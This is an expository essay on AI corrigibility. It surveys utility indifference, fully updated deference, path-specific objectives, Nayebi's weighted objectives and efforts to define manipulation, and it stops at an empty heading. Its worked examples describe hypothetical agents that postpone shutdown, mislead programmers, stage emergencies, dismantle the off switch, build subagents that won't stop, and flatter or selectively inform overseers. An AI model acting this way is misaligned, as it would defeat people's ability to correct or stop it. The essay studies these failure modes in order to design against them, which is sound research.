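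A reader worried that an agent serving only the present version of its principal would not stay that way. The agent can foresee that tomorrow it will serve tomorrow's version, who may want something else. It might therefore rewrite itself to serve today's version forever, just as an agent with any other goal would try to keep that goal from changing. If it instead cared about nothing after today, it might be unable to carry out long plans.

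Harms replied that this doesn't look like something a corrigible agent would do. An agent that noticed the conflict would tell its principal that tomorrow's version of itself might not serve today's version of them, and ask whether they considered that a flaw. If the principal already knew, the agent would leave things as they were.

In the formula, the agent's future behaviour is one more outcome that today's action can influence. To serve today's Prince, Cora stays open to correction if his words show that he wants her to keep listening to him, and binds herself to his current wishes if they show that he wants that instead. Harms conceded that an order such as "make paperclips" could be a problem. Cora interprets the order by considering which possible Princes would give it. If nearly all of them care only about paperclips, the order implies that she should ignore any later change of mind.

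Harms's fixed distribution Q keeps Cora, the agent, from gaining by making the values of Prince, her principal, more random. But Q favours simple values, so it could also lead her to mistake him for a fanatic. Most people who order paperclips just want to hold some paper together, and they also want other things, such as a quiet afternoon and the freedom to change the order. Q gives more weight to the possibility that Prince wants only paperclips, because those values are much simpler.

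### Doing what the principal wants now

Seth Herd, who works on AIs that follow instructions, suggested that Harms could avoid most of this machinery. In his view, a corrigible agent wants what its principal wants now. It doesn't guess what the principal will want next year or try to change the principal into someone who wants something easier. Most people don't want anyone to manipulate their future values, so the agent doesn't want that either.

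This has advantages over the similarity factor. Cora gives Prince the drug if he asks for it because he is tired of hangovers, but not if he would object. If he wants philosophy lessons and protection from the cult, she provides both and uses his present wishes to work out how much influence he is comfortable with. Nobody has to define what counts as doing nothing, choose the length of a pause or decide in advance how much a person's values may move. As in Christiano's argument from present preferences, the protection comes from the principal's objection to manipulation.

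Harms answered with an example in which, on Monday, he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make that happen. He said a corrigible AI would follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust were unjustified. He thought Herd's agent might rearrange them, because Monday's Harms wants the result.

Herd replied that in this case he both wants and doesn't want the change, so the agent should be confused and ask him when and how he would like it to influence him. This is a good answer if the mistrust is itself a wish. Someone can want to become fit but not by having a machine alter their brain, just as they can want to win a race but not by cheating.

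The answer is weaker if the mistrust rests on a mistake. Suppose Harms objects only because he thinks the procedure is dangerous, and the agent knows that it is safe. His deeper wishes then give him no reason to refuse. An agent that serves those wishes can treat his refusal as an error to work around, although he might later want to correct the mistake himself. Harms made the related point in the exchange that a very capable AI might not be confused about what a person wants even when that person is, so it may see no need to ask.

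### Fully updated deference

An agent that is sure it knows what its principal wants has no reason to listen to what the principal says. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from MIRI to the approach of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which wants AIs to optimise human preferences instead of their own.

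The approach tries to get deference from uncertainty. Suppose Cora thinks that Prince wants one of three things, each equally likely, and that he knows which. The right one is worth 10 if she provides it, and the others are worth 0. He could do the job himself less well, for a value of 7. When he reaches for the off switch, she infers that she has picked the wrong one. If her only alternative is another guess, letting him switch her off is better. But she has a further option, which is to put off the shutdown, study him until she knows what he wants and then provide it. Suppose the study costs 1:

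| What Cora does | Expected value, by her own estimate |
|---|---|
| Guesses and acts now | 3.3 |
| Lets Prince switch her off and do it himself | 7 |
| Puts off the shutdown, learns what he wants, then acts | 9 |

Once Cora has learned all she can about what Prince wants, her uncertainty no longer gives her a reason to defer to him. Because she can foresee this, she has a reason to resist the off switch now. Making Prince harder to read wouldn't solve the problem. Cora defers only because his actions are a good guide to what he wants, and whatever makes them a good guide also lets her learn from them.

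Her plan might turn out well for Prince if he really wants one of the three, but the danger is that he wants something else. *Astral Codex Ten* describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. It could study people for years and become certain of the colour without ever questioning whether it should make paperclips. Its designers would need to be able to stop it whatever it had concluded about their preferences.

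Harms applied this argument to Herd's proposal. If he writes in his diary that he wants the AI to do something, the entry is strong evidence of what he wants, so it isn't clear why a spoken command should have special standing. A sufficiently advanced AI might read his desires directly from his brain. If it judged that shutting down was a bad way to satisfy them, it would keep running after he told it to stop. It could also satisfy his present wish not to be manipulated and still leave him powerless, much as Alice is powerless when her servants read her face and ignore her orders.

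Herd agrees that an AI which guesses at people's wishes could go wrong, for example by deciding that he would prefer a simulated life as a celebrated hero to a better real world. He therefore prefers an agent that follows instructions and checks what they mean, although he acknowledges that this leaves much of the difficulty with the people giving the instructions. This approach makes the agent stop when told to, but it gives up some of the protection against manipulation, because Prince's instructions cover only what he says and evidently means, not wishes he has never thought to mention. An agent that follows his instructions perfectly can still choose which questions to ask him and when.

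Harms, writing as Raelifin, points to another gap with the example of an agent that has checked the details of a grocery trip with its principal and has time to think while it shops. Harms isn't sure what the agent would think about if it only did what its principal meant. If its goal were to be correctable, it could use the time to look for its own flaws.

### Earlier, current and later selves

The choice between Monday's Prince and Tuesday's arises for any AI that can influence the people it serves. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues gave a general model of this choice by adding a changing human to a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. At each step the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change which θ comes next.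 The model is "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach, so someone has to choose which θ's standards count.

Before Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, for example, he rates each of the AI's attempts to influence him at −100. Afterwards he rates it at 100. The AI's behaviour depends on which Bob does the rating:

| Whose preferences rate each step | What the AI does to Bob |
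|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves a sceptic alone, but keeps a believer believing, and converts him again if he stops |
| Bob as he is at each step, added up | Influences him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob as he is at the end | Influences him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob as he is now, for this step only | Leaves a sceptic alone, but goes on influencing a believer |

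The figure is three steps because the first attempt loses 100, the second recovers that loss, and the third produces a net gain. Carroll and colleagues proved a broader result for cases with two possible cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. An AI that adds up ratings as they come will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could.

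Shortening the AI's horizon is not a reliable fix. It rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less rewarding, but it also keeps the AI from considering long-term drawbacks. In another of their examples, a recommender that cares only about the next click always shows clickbait, while one that planned further ahead would stop because it would foresee the user coming to distrust its recommendations.

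Regularly updating the AI on what the person wants doesn't necessarily help either. Once Bob is a believer, he may sincerely ask to remain one. Herd's agent takes direction each day from the principal's current wishes, so if something has already changed those wishes, the agent will serve the changed ones.

The model leaves out part of Herd's case, because a reward function in it rates actions and events in the world and can't directly represent a preference about moving from one set of preferences to another. Bob can dislike seeing conspiracy theories, but he can't object directly to becoming a person who likes them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adding such preferences might help to show which influence is legitimate. Herd relies on those preferences, so the failures in the table don't refute him. But even if the model included them, a sceptical Bob might object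 to the change while a converted Bob was grateful for it, and the designer would still have to choose between them.

Carroll and colleagues also show that the mathematics alone doesn't determine this choice. They keep the numbers in Bob's example but change the story, and in some versions the AI's influence seems desirable. For example, a child who hates piano practice and the adult who is later glad of it could have the same two reward functions as the two Bobs.

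A person's wishes may conflict even at a single moment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on research in psychology and economics to argue that preferences come in layers, from immediate urges through practical goals and commitments to general values, and that these layers can conflict. People also tend to choose a larger, later reward over a smaller, sooner one while both are far off, then reverse their choice when the smaller one is close. On Wednesday, Prince may want to stay sober on Friday, but when Friday comes he may want a drink, even though he has learned nothing new. An agent that gave weight only to his current wishes would support his plan to stay sober on Wednesday and his wish to drink on Friday.

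Harms and Herd would both have the agent ask when it isn't sure. But asking can influence the answer. In the classic experiments that Kanwal and Tran cite, more people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described its results in terms of survival than when they gave the same figures as deaths. If Cora can predict how Prince will answer each version of a question, she can determine his answer by choosing the wording. She could ask in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a sign that he hasn't made up his mind, but she would still need to know what to do in the meantime.

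## Agents that have no stake in what the principal decides

Cora can determine Prince's answers by choosing her wording, which is dangerous mainly if she prefers one of the answers. An adviser with nothing to gain either way might word a question badly, but wouldn't search for the wording that produces a particular answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove the motive to steer people, whereas Harms adds a motive to protect them. Harms sees the appeal of removing it, since if an agent doesn't care what its principal decides, nothing it tells them can be an attempt to obtain a particular decision.

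### Equal value for either decision

Utility indifference applies this idea to the shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) states the rule that an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it would have expected if it hadn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) credits Soares and colleagues with a way to add this to any utility function, and contrasts their method with its own, in which a robot defers because it might be wrong about what people want. Indifference has the advantage that it doesn't weaken as the agent learns more about its principal.

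In the earlier example of the shutdown problem, normal work was worth 10 and shutdown 0, so the agent gained by misleading its programmers. Suppose the designer now tops up the value of shutdown until it matches the value of continuing:

| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Value if nobody presses | Value if someone presses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
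| Misleads the programmers | 10% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stages an emergency | 90% | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The chance of a press no longer affects the result. Both tricks use up 1 unit of normal work and gain nothing, so the agent reports honestly.

The agent prefers honesty only because using a trick lowers its utility. Otherwise, all three options would be worth 10 and it would have no reason to prefer honesty. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports the same result in a simulation of an agent that builds cars. When tampering with the button reduces car production, the agent leaves the button alone, but when tampering doesn't reduce production, the agent is indifferent to it. The paper recommends building the button so that pressing or disabling it would use up a lot of resources.

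An agent that is indifferent to being switched off can still have a reason to tamper with its shutdown button if doing so helps its work. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives the example of an AI that finds another use for the button's hardware. If using the parts would raise the value of its normal work from 10 to 10.1, the AI dismantles the button.

The top-up is also hard to calculate. Suppose normal work will be worth 20 if demand is high and 0 if demand is low, with equal chances. If the designer sets the value of shutdown to the average value of work when nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent can gain by frightening the programmers into pressing it whenever demand is low. Work then continues only when demand is high, so shutdown is also worth 20, and the agent's expected value rises from 10 to 20. A better rule gives the agent what work would have brought in the same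 circumstances if nobody had pressed the button, which is 0 when demand is low. But this requires the agent to reason about something that didn't happen. If an agent threatens someone with a gun and they are certain to press the button, it must work out what would have followed if they hadn't. Harms worries that reasoning from such strange premises will lead to strange conclusions.

### What indifference leaves out

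*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which utility indifference keeps people in charge. The most important is that the agent's best plan, assuming nobody will ask it to shut down, must leave the human vigilant and able to shut down everything, including any subagents. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it is the better option as far as they can tell. The proof assumes that this condition holds, but an indifferent agent has no reason to make it hold, since it doesn't prepare for a shutdown request at all. *Human Control* notes that the agent may therefore build subagents that won't shut down.

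Harms similarly complains that an indifferent agent has no reason to do what he wants an agent to do, which is to repair a broken stop button, volunteer information its principal needs and ask before doing anything strange. If the agent's normal work is worth 10 units to it and repairing the button would take time worth 0.1, the repair would leave it with 9.9, so it leaves the button broken.

Harms's more serious objection is that the agent still has reasons to influence people that are unrelated to the shutdown button. Suppose flattering the engineers would win the agent a larger budget, which would raise the value of its work from 10 to 12. Shutdown would then be worth 12 as well, so the agent flatters them because it gains whether or not they shut it down. If the flattery also makes them less inclined to look for its mistakes, the agent loses nothing. Harms expects an indifferent agent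 to persuade people that it is their ally and to make them docile, because docile people are more useful to it. In his most extreme example, it releases a weapon that kills everyone, because people can interfere with it without touching the button. He acknowledges that MIRI never claimed indifference would produce broad corrigibility.

A designer could try to make the agent indifferent to the budget too, and then to every other decision people make about its work. But someone would have to list those decisions, and flattery that changed an engineer's character might affect many that nobody had listed. It would be simpler to give the agent no credit for anything it achieves by changing the engineer.

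### Ignoring effects that run through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose an objective of this kind. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one example. Their method traces the causal paths from the agent's action to its reward and removes those that pass through the delicate part, so nobody has to say which beliefs are good.

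In practice, the agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z₀)]

U is the total reward, a is the action under consideration, and Z₀ is the preferences the person would have had if the agent had taken the default action. Since Z₀ doesn't depend on a, the agent can't increase its reward by changing anyone's preferences.

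Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. The robot can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. With the new objective, the robot calculates as if the person will still be on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot notices this and takes the short way.

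Unlike a penalty for changing people, a path-specific objective treats such changes as neither good nor bad, which avoids two of the difficulties with Harms's value-similarity factor. Cora can build the fortress that keeps out the cult without being penalized for its effect on Prince's values. She also gains nothing from the campaign of remarks over dinner that Harms's formula rewarded, because the extra power came entirely from Prince losing his taste for alcohol, and the new objective is calculated as if he still had it.

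But an agent that ignores a harm has no reason to avoid it. If a cheaper brand of tea happened to contain the drug that would stop Prince from wanting to drink, Cora would buy it to save money. The method removes her incentive to influence him but does nothing to prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues say their agents are safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions which aren't aimed at it seldom damage it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut when used as a mallet.

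The experimenters tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. At intervals, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. The experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

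Over 100 runs, preferences still drifted with the path-specific objective, but less than without it. The recommendations were about as accurate, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people what they already liked. The simulation shows that an agent can change people considerably without any incentive to do so, but it was unstable by design, so it doesn't measure how much influence would remain with real users.

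Unintended influence is also more likely in some cases than in others. Farquhar and colleagues consider a user for whom the most interesting articles happen to be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that aims only to interest this user will radicalise them as reliably as one that aims to radicalise them. Political opinions might be stable where people hear from many sides, but that is an empirical question, and opinions could become less stable if one assistant supplied most of what a person read.

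The method is also hard to apply, because the designer has to draw the causal diagram, observe something as private as a preference, and choose the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish how much of an effect came through the person's preferences, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate, and that choice determines whether the method prevents lying. If only Alice's tastes are delicate, the servant who falsely tells her that the old cook has returned still gains from the lie, because it works through her beliefs. If her beliefs are delicate as well, the servant gains nothing by lying to her, but also gains nothing by telling her the truth.

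### The adviser who has to care

Steven Byrnes, who is looking for a notion of manipulation that he could build into an AI's motives, has considered the general form of this approach. The AI would give people relevant information without aiming to make them want any particular thing. They might change their minds after hearing it, but nobody would have chosen the information for that purpose. Byrnes thinks this approach fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well and has a lot of merit.

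Byrnes rejects this kind of agent because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to work out true and important things, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people. He doesn't think the kind of AI he studies, which would learn and plan somewhat as a brain does, could explain a new and counterintuitive idea without caring whether its listener understood. Good teachers notice where a student is confused, try another example and check whether it worked. An AI that did none of this would be incomprehensible, or would produce plausible material of little value. Byrnes would prefer something like a disagreeable nerd who badly wants people to get the point.

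An agent that makes sure a person understands something is optimising that person's beliefs. Byrnes argues that beliefs and desires are too entangled for this to leave the person's desires unchanged. For example, if Cora makes sure that Prince understands what alcohol is doing to his liver, she can predict that he may want to drink less.

One possible answer is for Cora to aim only for Prince to understand the argument about his liver, well enough to explain it and the best replies to it, and not for him to accept it. Schools do something like this when they examine students on political theories. This would stop Cora from pressing on after Prince had understood and disagreed. But Byrnes wants an adviser that cares what people believe at the end of the discussion, since a government that could recite a warning about AI and still dismissed it would be no safer. Such an adviser is hard to tell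 from a sincere crank. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that a conspiracy theorist also notices where people are "confused" and works hard to set them straight.

Another reader suggested that an AI should optimise its influence on people's beliefs only in permitted ways, which would depend on the situation and often look only a short way ahead. A tutor, for example, might choose its next explanation by predicting whether the student can solve the next problem. It wouldn't consider whether the student will choose a career in mathematics or like the tutor more next year. This restriction keeps most of what makes a teacher useful and rules out the year-long campaign that made an engineer dislike shutting anything down, provided that the campaign needed planning.

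Even an agent with a short horizon can change what someone wants, since one conversation may be enough. A permitted aim such as "help him understand this argument" may therefore allow a good deal of influence on his desires. The agent may also miss long-term harm, as the recommender that always showed clickbait did. The permissions have to make up for both problems, so someone must decide which aims are safe in which situations. This is easier to decide for an AI that tutors mathematics than for one that advises people on whether to trust AI systems, because the adviser's makers may have an interest in the answer.

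### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, lets the agent keep a stake in the principal's decision but ranks other things above that stake. The agent's objective has five terms, weighted to put safety before the task.

In the basic version, an assistant plays a single round with a human. It can act at once, which disables the off switch, or shut itself down, or send a message and wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the smallest side effect that the low-impact term can register costs 0.5. Weights of 73 for deference, 43 for the off switch, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 1 for the task then satisfy Nayebi's conditions:

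| Breach | Cost to the agent | Most it could gain from the other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | 2 × 73 = 146 | 2 × 42 + 41 + 20 = 145 |
| Lying | 2 × 42 = 84 | 41 + 20 = 61 |
| Causing a side effect | at least 0.5 × 41 = 20.5 | 20 |

Under the first theorem, the best policy with such weights always waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, says nothing false, has the least possible impact and otherwise pursues the task. The second theorem covers an agent that has learned its terms imperfectly or plans imperfectly. It gives an upper limit on the probability of acting without approval, lying and causing a side effect that the low-impact term registers. This limit grows in proportion to the errors in learning and planning.

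The third theorem extends this to many rounds and to copies that the agent makes of itself, but only under strict conditions. Each safety margin has to exceed everything the agent might gain in later rounds. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't achieve this if the agent values the next round at least half as much as the present one, and suggests capping rewards. The condition is stricter for the low-impact term, which has the smallest of the four safety weights. It follows from the definitions that its margin is large enough only if the agent values the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one. An agent that discounts the future so steeply would have little reason to reshape anyone slowly.

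None of the theorems covers changes in the principal's preferences. They model the human as a fixed rule for responding to what the human sees and hears, and the task's value as a fixed function of the state of the world. The closest they come to modeling gradual influence is a "control meter", which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people lose control. The designer decides how much each kind of action moves the meter, so a year of flattery would raise it only if the designer had rated flattery as risky. The guarantee about the meter is also weak. If none of the three failures occurs, the probability that the meter ever passes a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and T = 10, that bound is about 98.8%.

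The assistant still tries to influence the decision within the rules. In the proof, once the higher-priority terms are satisfied, it chooses among the remaining truthful messages by how the human will respond. Suppose the assistant values the task at 10 and being switched off at 0. If one truthful report would win approval 90% of the time and an equally harmless one 50% of the time, the assistant sends the first, because its expected value is 9 rather than 5. A good adviser would do the same if the task term is right. But when the task term is wrong, which is when correction matters most, the assistant chooses the true sentences most likely to get a bad plan approved.

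Nayebi replies in the published version that the low-impact term blocks statements that are true but mislead people towards irreversible outcomes, but how much it blocks depends on what the term measures. One measure tracks the highest chance of a shutdown that any behaviour by the people around the agent could produce. If Prince can still reach the switch, this measure stays at 1 even after Cora has talked him out of ever using it. Another suggested measure penalises the agent for getting people to change the agent's values, but neither measure registers a change in people's own values.

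A designer could add a measure of the principal's values to the low-impact term, and the theorems would then also limit changes to those values. Cora would again lose points for teaching Prince philosophy, as she did under Harms's factor, but this time no amount of usefulness could offset the loss.

Without such a measure, the agent's corrigibility doesn't depend on what sort of person oversees it. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, using an example in which the overseer approves everything. The task is worth −2 and switching the agent off is worth −1, but the overseer approves the task every time. The agent waits for approval, tells the truth, leaves the switch working, and then does the task. To show that the design benefits people, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer, as *Human Control* does. The engineer who has come to dislike shutting anything down is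 no longer vigilant, and the agent that caused this could still satisfy every condition for corrigibility in the first theorem.

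## Whether manipulation can be defined without an account of human values

Harms's value-similarity factor, path-specific objectives and Nayebi's low-impact term all leave designers to decide which changes in a person an AI must avoid causing. Designers wouldn't have to decide this if they had a good definition of manipulation, one that included Cora brainwashing Prince but not Cora teaching him philosophy. Steven Byrnes looked for such a definition in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He currently guesses that none exists, or at least none that would help build a safe AI.

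### Byrnes's argument

People's goals are partly unsettled. A student who can't choose between medicine and music may have no hidden preference to discover. Her eventual preference will depend on whom she meets and what she reads, and perhaps on the order. An adviser can't simply serve the goals she already has, because the advice helps form her goals.

People can still usually tell counsel from manipulation without much trouble. Byrnes thinks they do this with an intuition about free will. When we watch a man reach for his coffee, we can't predict each movement of his arm, but we can predict that he will drink, and we explain this by saying that he wants to. Intuitively, the want starts with him and nothing causes it. Finding a cause makes the decision seem less his. For example, if he learns that ghrelin, a hormone from his empty stomach, made him buy a cake, the purchase feels a little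 less like his choice.

On this view, a person is manipulated when their action originates in someone else's will. If Bob lies to a colleague about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the press back to Bob. We assign blame in the same way, so if Bob brainwashes her into wanting to rob a bank, he is at least partly responsible for the robbery.

Manipulation is hard to define because everyone's wants have causes. Prince's taste for alcohol comes from his genes, his friends and the bars near his house, and his dislike of manipulation has causes too. An AI that understood him well would find causes behind all his wishes, including those he considers most his own, and could predict how its remarks would change them. Byrnes therefore expects an AI to rely less on the notion of manipulation as it gets better at prediction. A capable enough AI might come to influence people the way a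 programmer arranges buttons on a screen, without considering whether to let them decide for themselves.

People also tend to call influence "counsel" if they like the result and "manipulation" if they don't. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a tactic seems manipulative may depend on whether the act it steers someone away from is seriously immoral. If so, nobody can apply the word "manipulation" correctly without some view of right and wrong.

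Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips but also wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people. It might gradually shift the norms towards making paperclips while regarding itself as a helpful adviser, in which case its wish to avoid manipulation would not constrain it.

He bases his conclusion on the fact that every definition he could think of failed, so someone may still find a better one. He is also writing about AIs that would learn somewhat like a brain does, and he only has ideas for how to give them fairly simple goals. He declines to comment on language models, which can at least learn from text how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation".

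### The problem corrigibility was meant to avoid

Corrigibility is appealing partly because designers don't have to specify human values in advance. If the AI gets something wrong, people can correct it. But if a corrigible AI has to avoid manipulation, and avoiding manipulation requires knowing which changes of mind are good, designers still face the problem of specifying human values.

Wei Dai, who had long been sceptical that corrigibility would let people avoid having to understand human values, put this complaint to Harms. He asked how people who don't understand their values will stop their own AI, or someone else's, from manipulating them. He took the trouble with the value-similarity factor as a sign that his worry was valid and that researchers had made essentially no progress on it. He also felt misled by Harms's early optimism, because Harms had called corrigibility a single, intuitive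 property when it depends heavily on the idea of leaving the principal's values alone, which nobody knows how to formalise.

Harms conceded that his formalism requires the AI to develop at least a rough model of human values so that it can avoid disrupting them. He still thinks people don't need to work out those values before they build the AI.

This reply sensibly suggests that Cora could learn what Prince cares about without having a list in advance, much as removal workers learn from each customer which objects to handle carefully. But removal workers already know what it means to break a vase. Cora would also need to know what it means to damage a value, since a value that changes after a good argument isn't damaged. Dai's complaint applies to that knowledge, which Cora could lack even with a perfect model of what Prince wants today.

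### A year of true statements

Suppose Prince has always voted for the party that promises lower taxes. Every morning he asks an assistant for the news. Over a year it tells him a great deal about hospital waiting lists and almost nothing about how hospitals waste money, choosing its stories so that he will vote for the party that would raise taxes to pay for hospitals. Everything it tells him is true, and at the next election he votes for that party.

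Many people would call this manipulation. They would be less likely to if Prince had heard the same stories from a friend who follows hospital news and doesn't care how he votes. A useful definition should distinguish the assistant from the friend, and to avoid Dai's complaint, the distinction should not depend on whether taxes ought to rise.

Manipulation could be defined as causing false beliefs. One of Byrnes's readers proposed a broad version, which covers selecting facts so that the listener's beliefs become less accurate. The assistant manipulates Prince under this definition if he concludes that hospitals waste nothing. Suppose instead that he knew little about waiting lists or waste at the start, and now knows a lot about waiting lists but still little about waste. His beliefs are more accurate than before, yet the assistant has still changed his vote.

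A designer could also forbid important omissions, but no news summary can include everything, and which omissions are important depends on what ought to matter to a voter. Someone who cares mainly about sick people and someone who cares mainly about public money would disagree about what the assistant should have added.

Another family of definitions requires the manipulator to bypass the person's reasoning. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donor forms as a possible example. Making donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. The assistant doesn't bypass Prince's reasoning, since he thinks about the waiting lists and decides that they matter more than his tax bill. Similarly, a politician who privately doubts that God exists can win religious voters by quoting scripture, a trick that works only because the voters reason from their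 beliefs.

The definition could also include influence through emotion or wording, as when a surgeon quotes an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate to encourage patients to choose it. But the surgeon has to use some wording, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of such nudges therefore see nothing manipulative in the choice. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues note that one definition that includes emotion might count a harmless story as manipulation because it plays on people's feelings. An account of someone waiting two years in pain probably should affect how Prince votes. To say how much, a designer needs a view about which feelings belong in a political decision.

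### What Prince would conclude on reflection

Byrnes considers defining manipulation by reference to what a person would eventually conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI manipulates Prince if it pushes him away from that conclusion, and counsels him if it pushes him towards it. Unlike the null-policy baseline, this definition would let an AI help people improve their values.

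But the definition classifies influence only by the direction in which it moves someone. If Prince would have favoured the hospitals after long reflection, the assistant's campaign counts as legitimate advice, and so does any lie or drug that moved him the same way. If he would have stayed with lower taxes, even the friend was manipulating him. A designer could add a rule against improper methods, but the definition was supposed to determine which methods are improper.

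Byrnes also questions whether reflection has a definite result. A person with infinite time might go mad, and some people might never arrive at true beliefs. An AI that followed the conclusions of an imagined Prince might not accept correction from the real one. He leaves open whether this approach would define manipulation or be closer to teaching an AI human values in full.

A proposal from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to get AIs to report what they know, replaces the single imagined person with many. According to one of Byrnes's readers, who had low confidence in this account, the AI considers all the actions it could take and all the people Prince might become as a result. It takes an action only if those people approve of it on the whole. Suppose an advertisement would make anyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. The Prince who had seen it would approve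 of showing it, but most other possible Princes could ask an honest AI what would follow. They would be horrified and would outvote him.

This works well against rare and peculiar tricks, but it is less decisive about ordinary influence. In the reader's example, an AI could give someone an experience that makes them care one unit more about cats relative to dogs, and no available experience would have the opposite effect. If half of the person's possible futures include the experience, their values might reasonably shift by half a unit. If the experience is hard to arrange, fewer futures might include it and the shift would be smaller. The assistant could equally have chosen a year of stories about waste for Prince. If those stories would have moved him just as far the other way, averaging over both years would leave his vote where it was. Someone has to choose how much weight each possible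 year gets and which future Princes are too confused or corrupted to have a say, and the result depends on those choices.

### Whether the message depends on the conclusion

The definition that best handles the hospital case counts a speaker as manipulative if they would have said something else had their words led to a different conclusion. The friend would have talked about waiting lists even if this had made Prince keener on tax cuts, whereas the assistant would have switched to other stories. This explains why the same words are innocent from the friend and manipulative from the assistant, and it doesn't require a view about taxes. The definition is close to requiring indifference to the principal's conclusions, and it has the same drawback, since a good teacher isn't indifferent to what students conclude.

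Suppose Prince decides that the waiting lists are long because nurses are lazy. A good adviser would tell him how many nursing jobs are vacant, but wouldn't have mentioned it if he had already understood this. The adviser's words depend on Prince's conclusion, so by this definition it has manipulated him. A designer could let the adviser respond to mistakes but not to opinions. That works for the number of vacancies, but it is harder to apply if Prince decides that long waits are acceptable, because people disagree about whether this is a mistake.

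The definition also needs to cover more than the speaker. Suppose a hospital company writes a list of true stories and pays for an assistant that reads one to Prince every morning. The assistant would read the same list whatever Prince concluded, but the company chose the stories to change his vote. Training could have a similar effect. If an assistant were rewarded in training for sentences that changed people's votes, it might later repeat them out of habit, without any plan. So the designer would have to ask how the stories came to be chosen, including how training influenced the choice.

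Even with those additions, the definition leaves out accidental influence. A year of conversation with the friend could change Prince as much as a year with the assistant. That may be acceptable for one friend, but it is more worrying for an AI system that talks to millions of voters and happens to be interested in hospitals.

### Wanting without free will

Harms thinks Byrnes gives up too much. He agrees that the everyday notion of wanting is confused, but thinks most of it can survive without uncaused free will. In control theory, a system controls for something if it acts to push an error signal towards zero. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when it measures a lower temperature. An engineer can say that it controls for 20 degrees and also explain who set the target and how the wiring works. Harms thinks people's wants can have causes in the same way, and that corrigibility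 is still a coherent idea once someone has revised the notion of wanting accordingly.

Byrnes replied that the two views are compatible, because an everyday concept can be a bundle of associations that don't fit together while a precise concept covers many of the same cases. He mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in a 1984 book that free will is compatible with causation, then wrote in a 2015 preface that perhaps he should have recommended dropping the term.

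Harms's answer removes one part of the sceptical argument by showing that a want can be real even though it has causes. It also helps explain interference. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat's sensor, the heating stays off in a cold room, and we can explain what has gone wrong by referring to its target of 20 degrees. Lying to Prince about polling hours interferes in much the same way.

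But if someone turns the dial to 23, the thermostat controls for 23 degrees as well as it did for 20, and control theory provides no way to determine who was entitled to turn the dial. Byrnes makes a similar objection to a proposal that identifies agents by their ability to reach predictable ends through unpredictable means. If an AI brainwashed a person into wanting paperclips, and the person then devised a clever plan to make them, that person would still be an agent by this standard.

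Harms does have a rule that the AI shouldn't turn the dial. He worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. It may still give him facts that only change his plans, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection to Harms's penalty, but added that he doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into an AI.

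Under Harms's rule, the assistant did wrong if its stories made Prince care more about patients, but not if they only informed him that patients were waiting longer. Prince might not be able to say which happened. The rule would also forbid the friend's stories if an AI told them for innocent reasons, since it covers any change in what Prince ultimately cares about. Harms calls the rule a stopgap and agrees that it is bad.

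### The AI's own notion of manipulation

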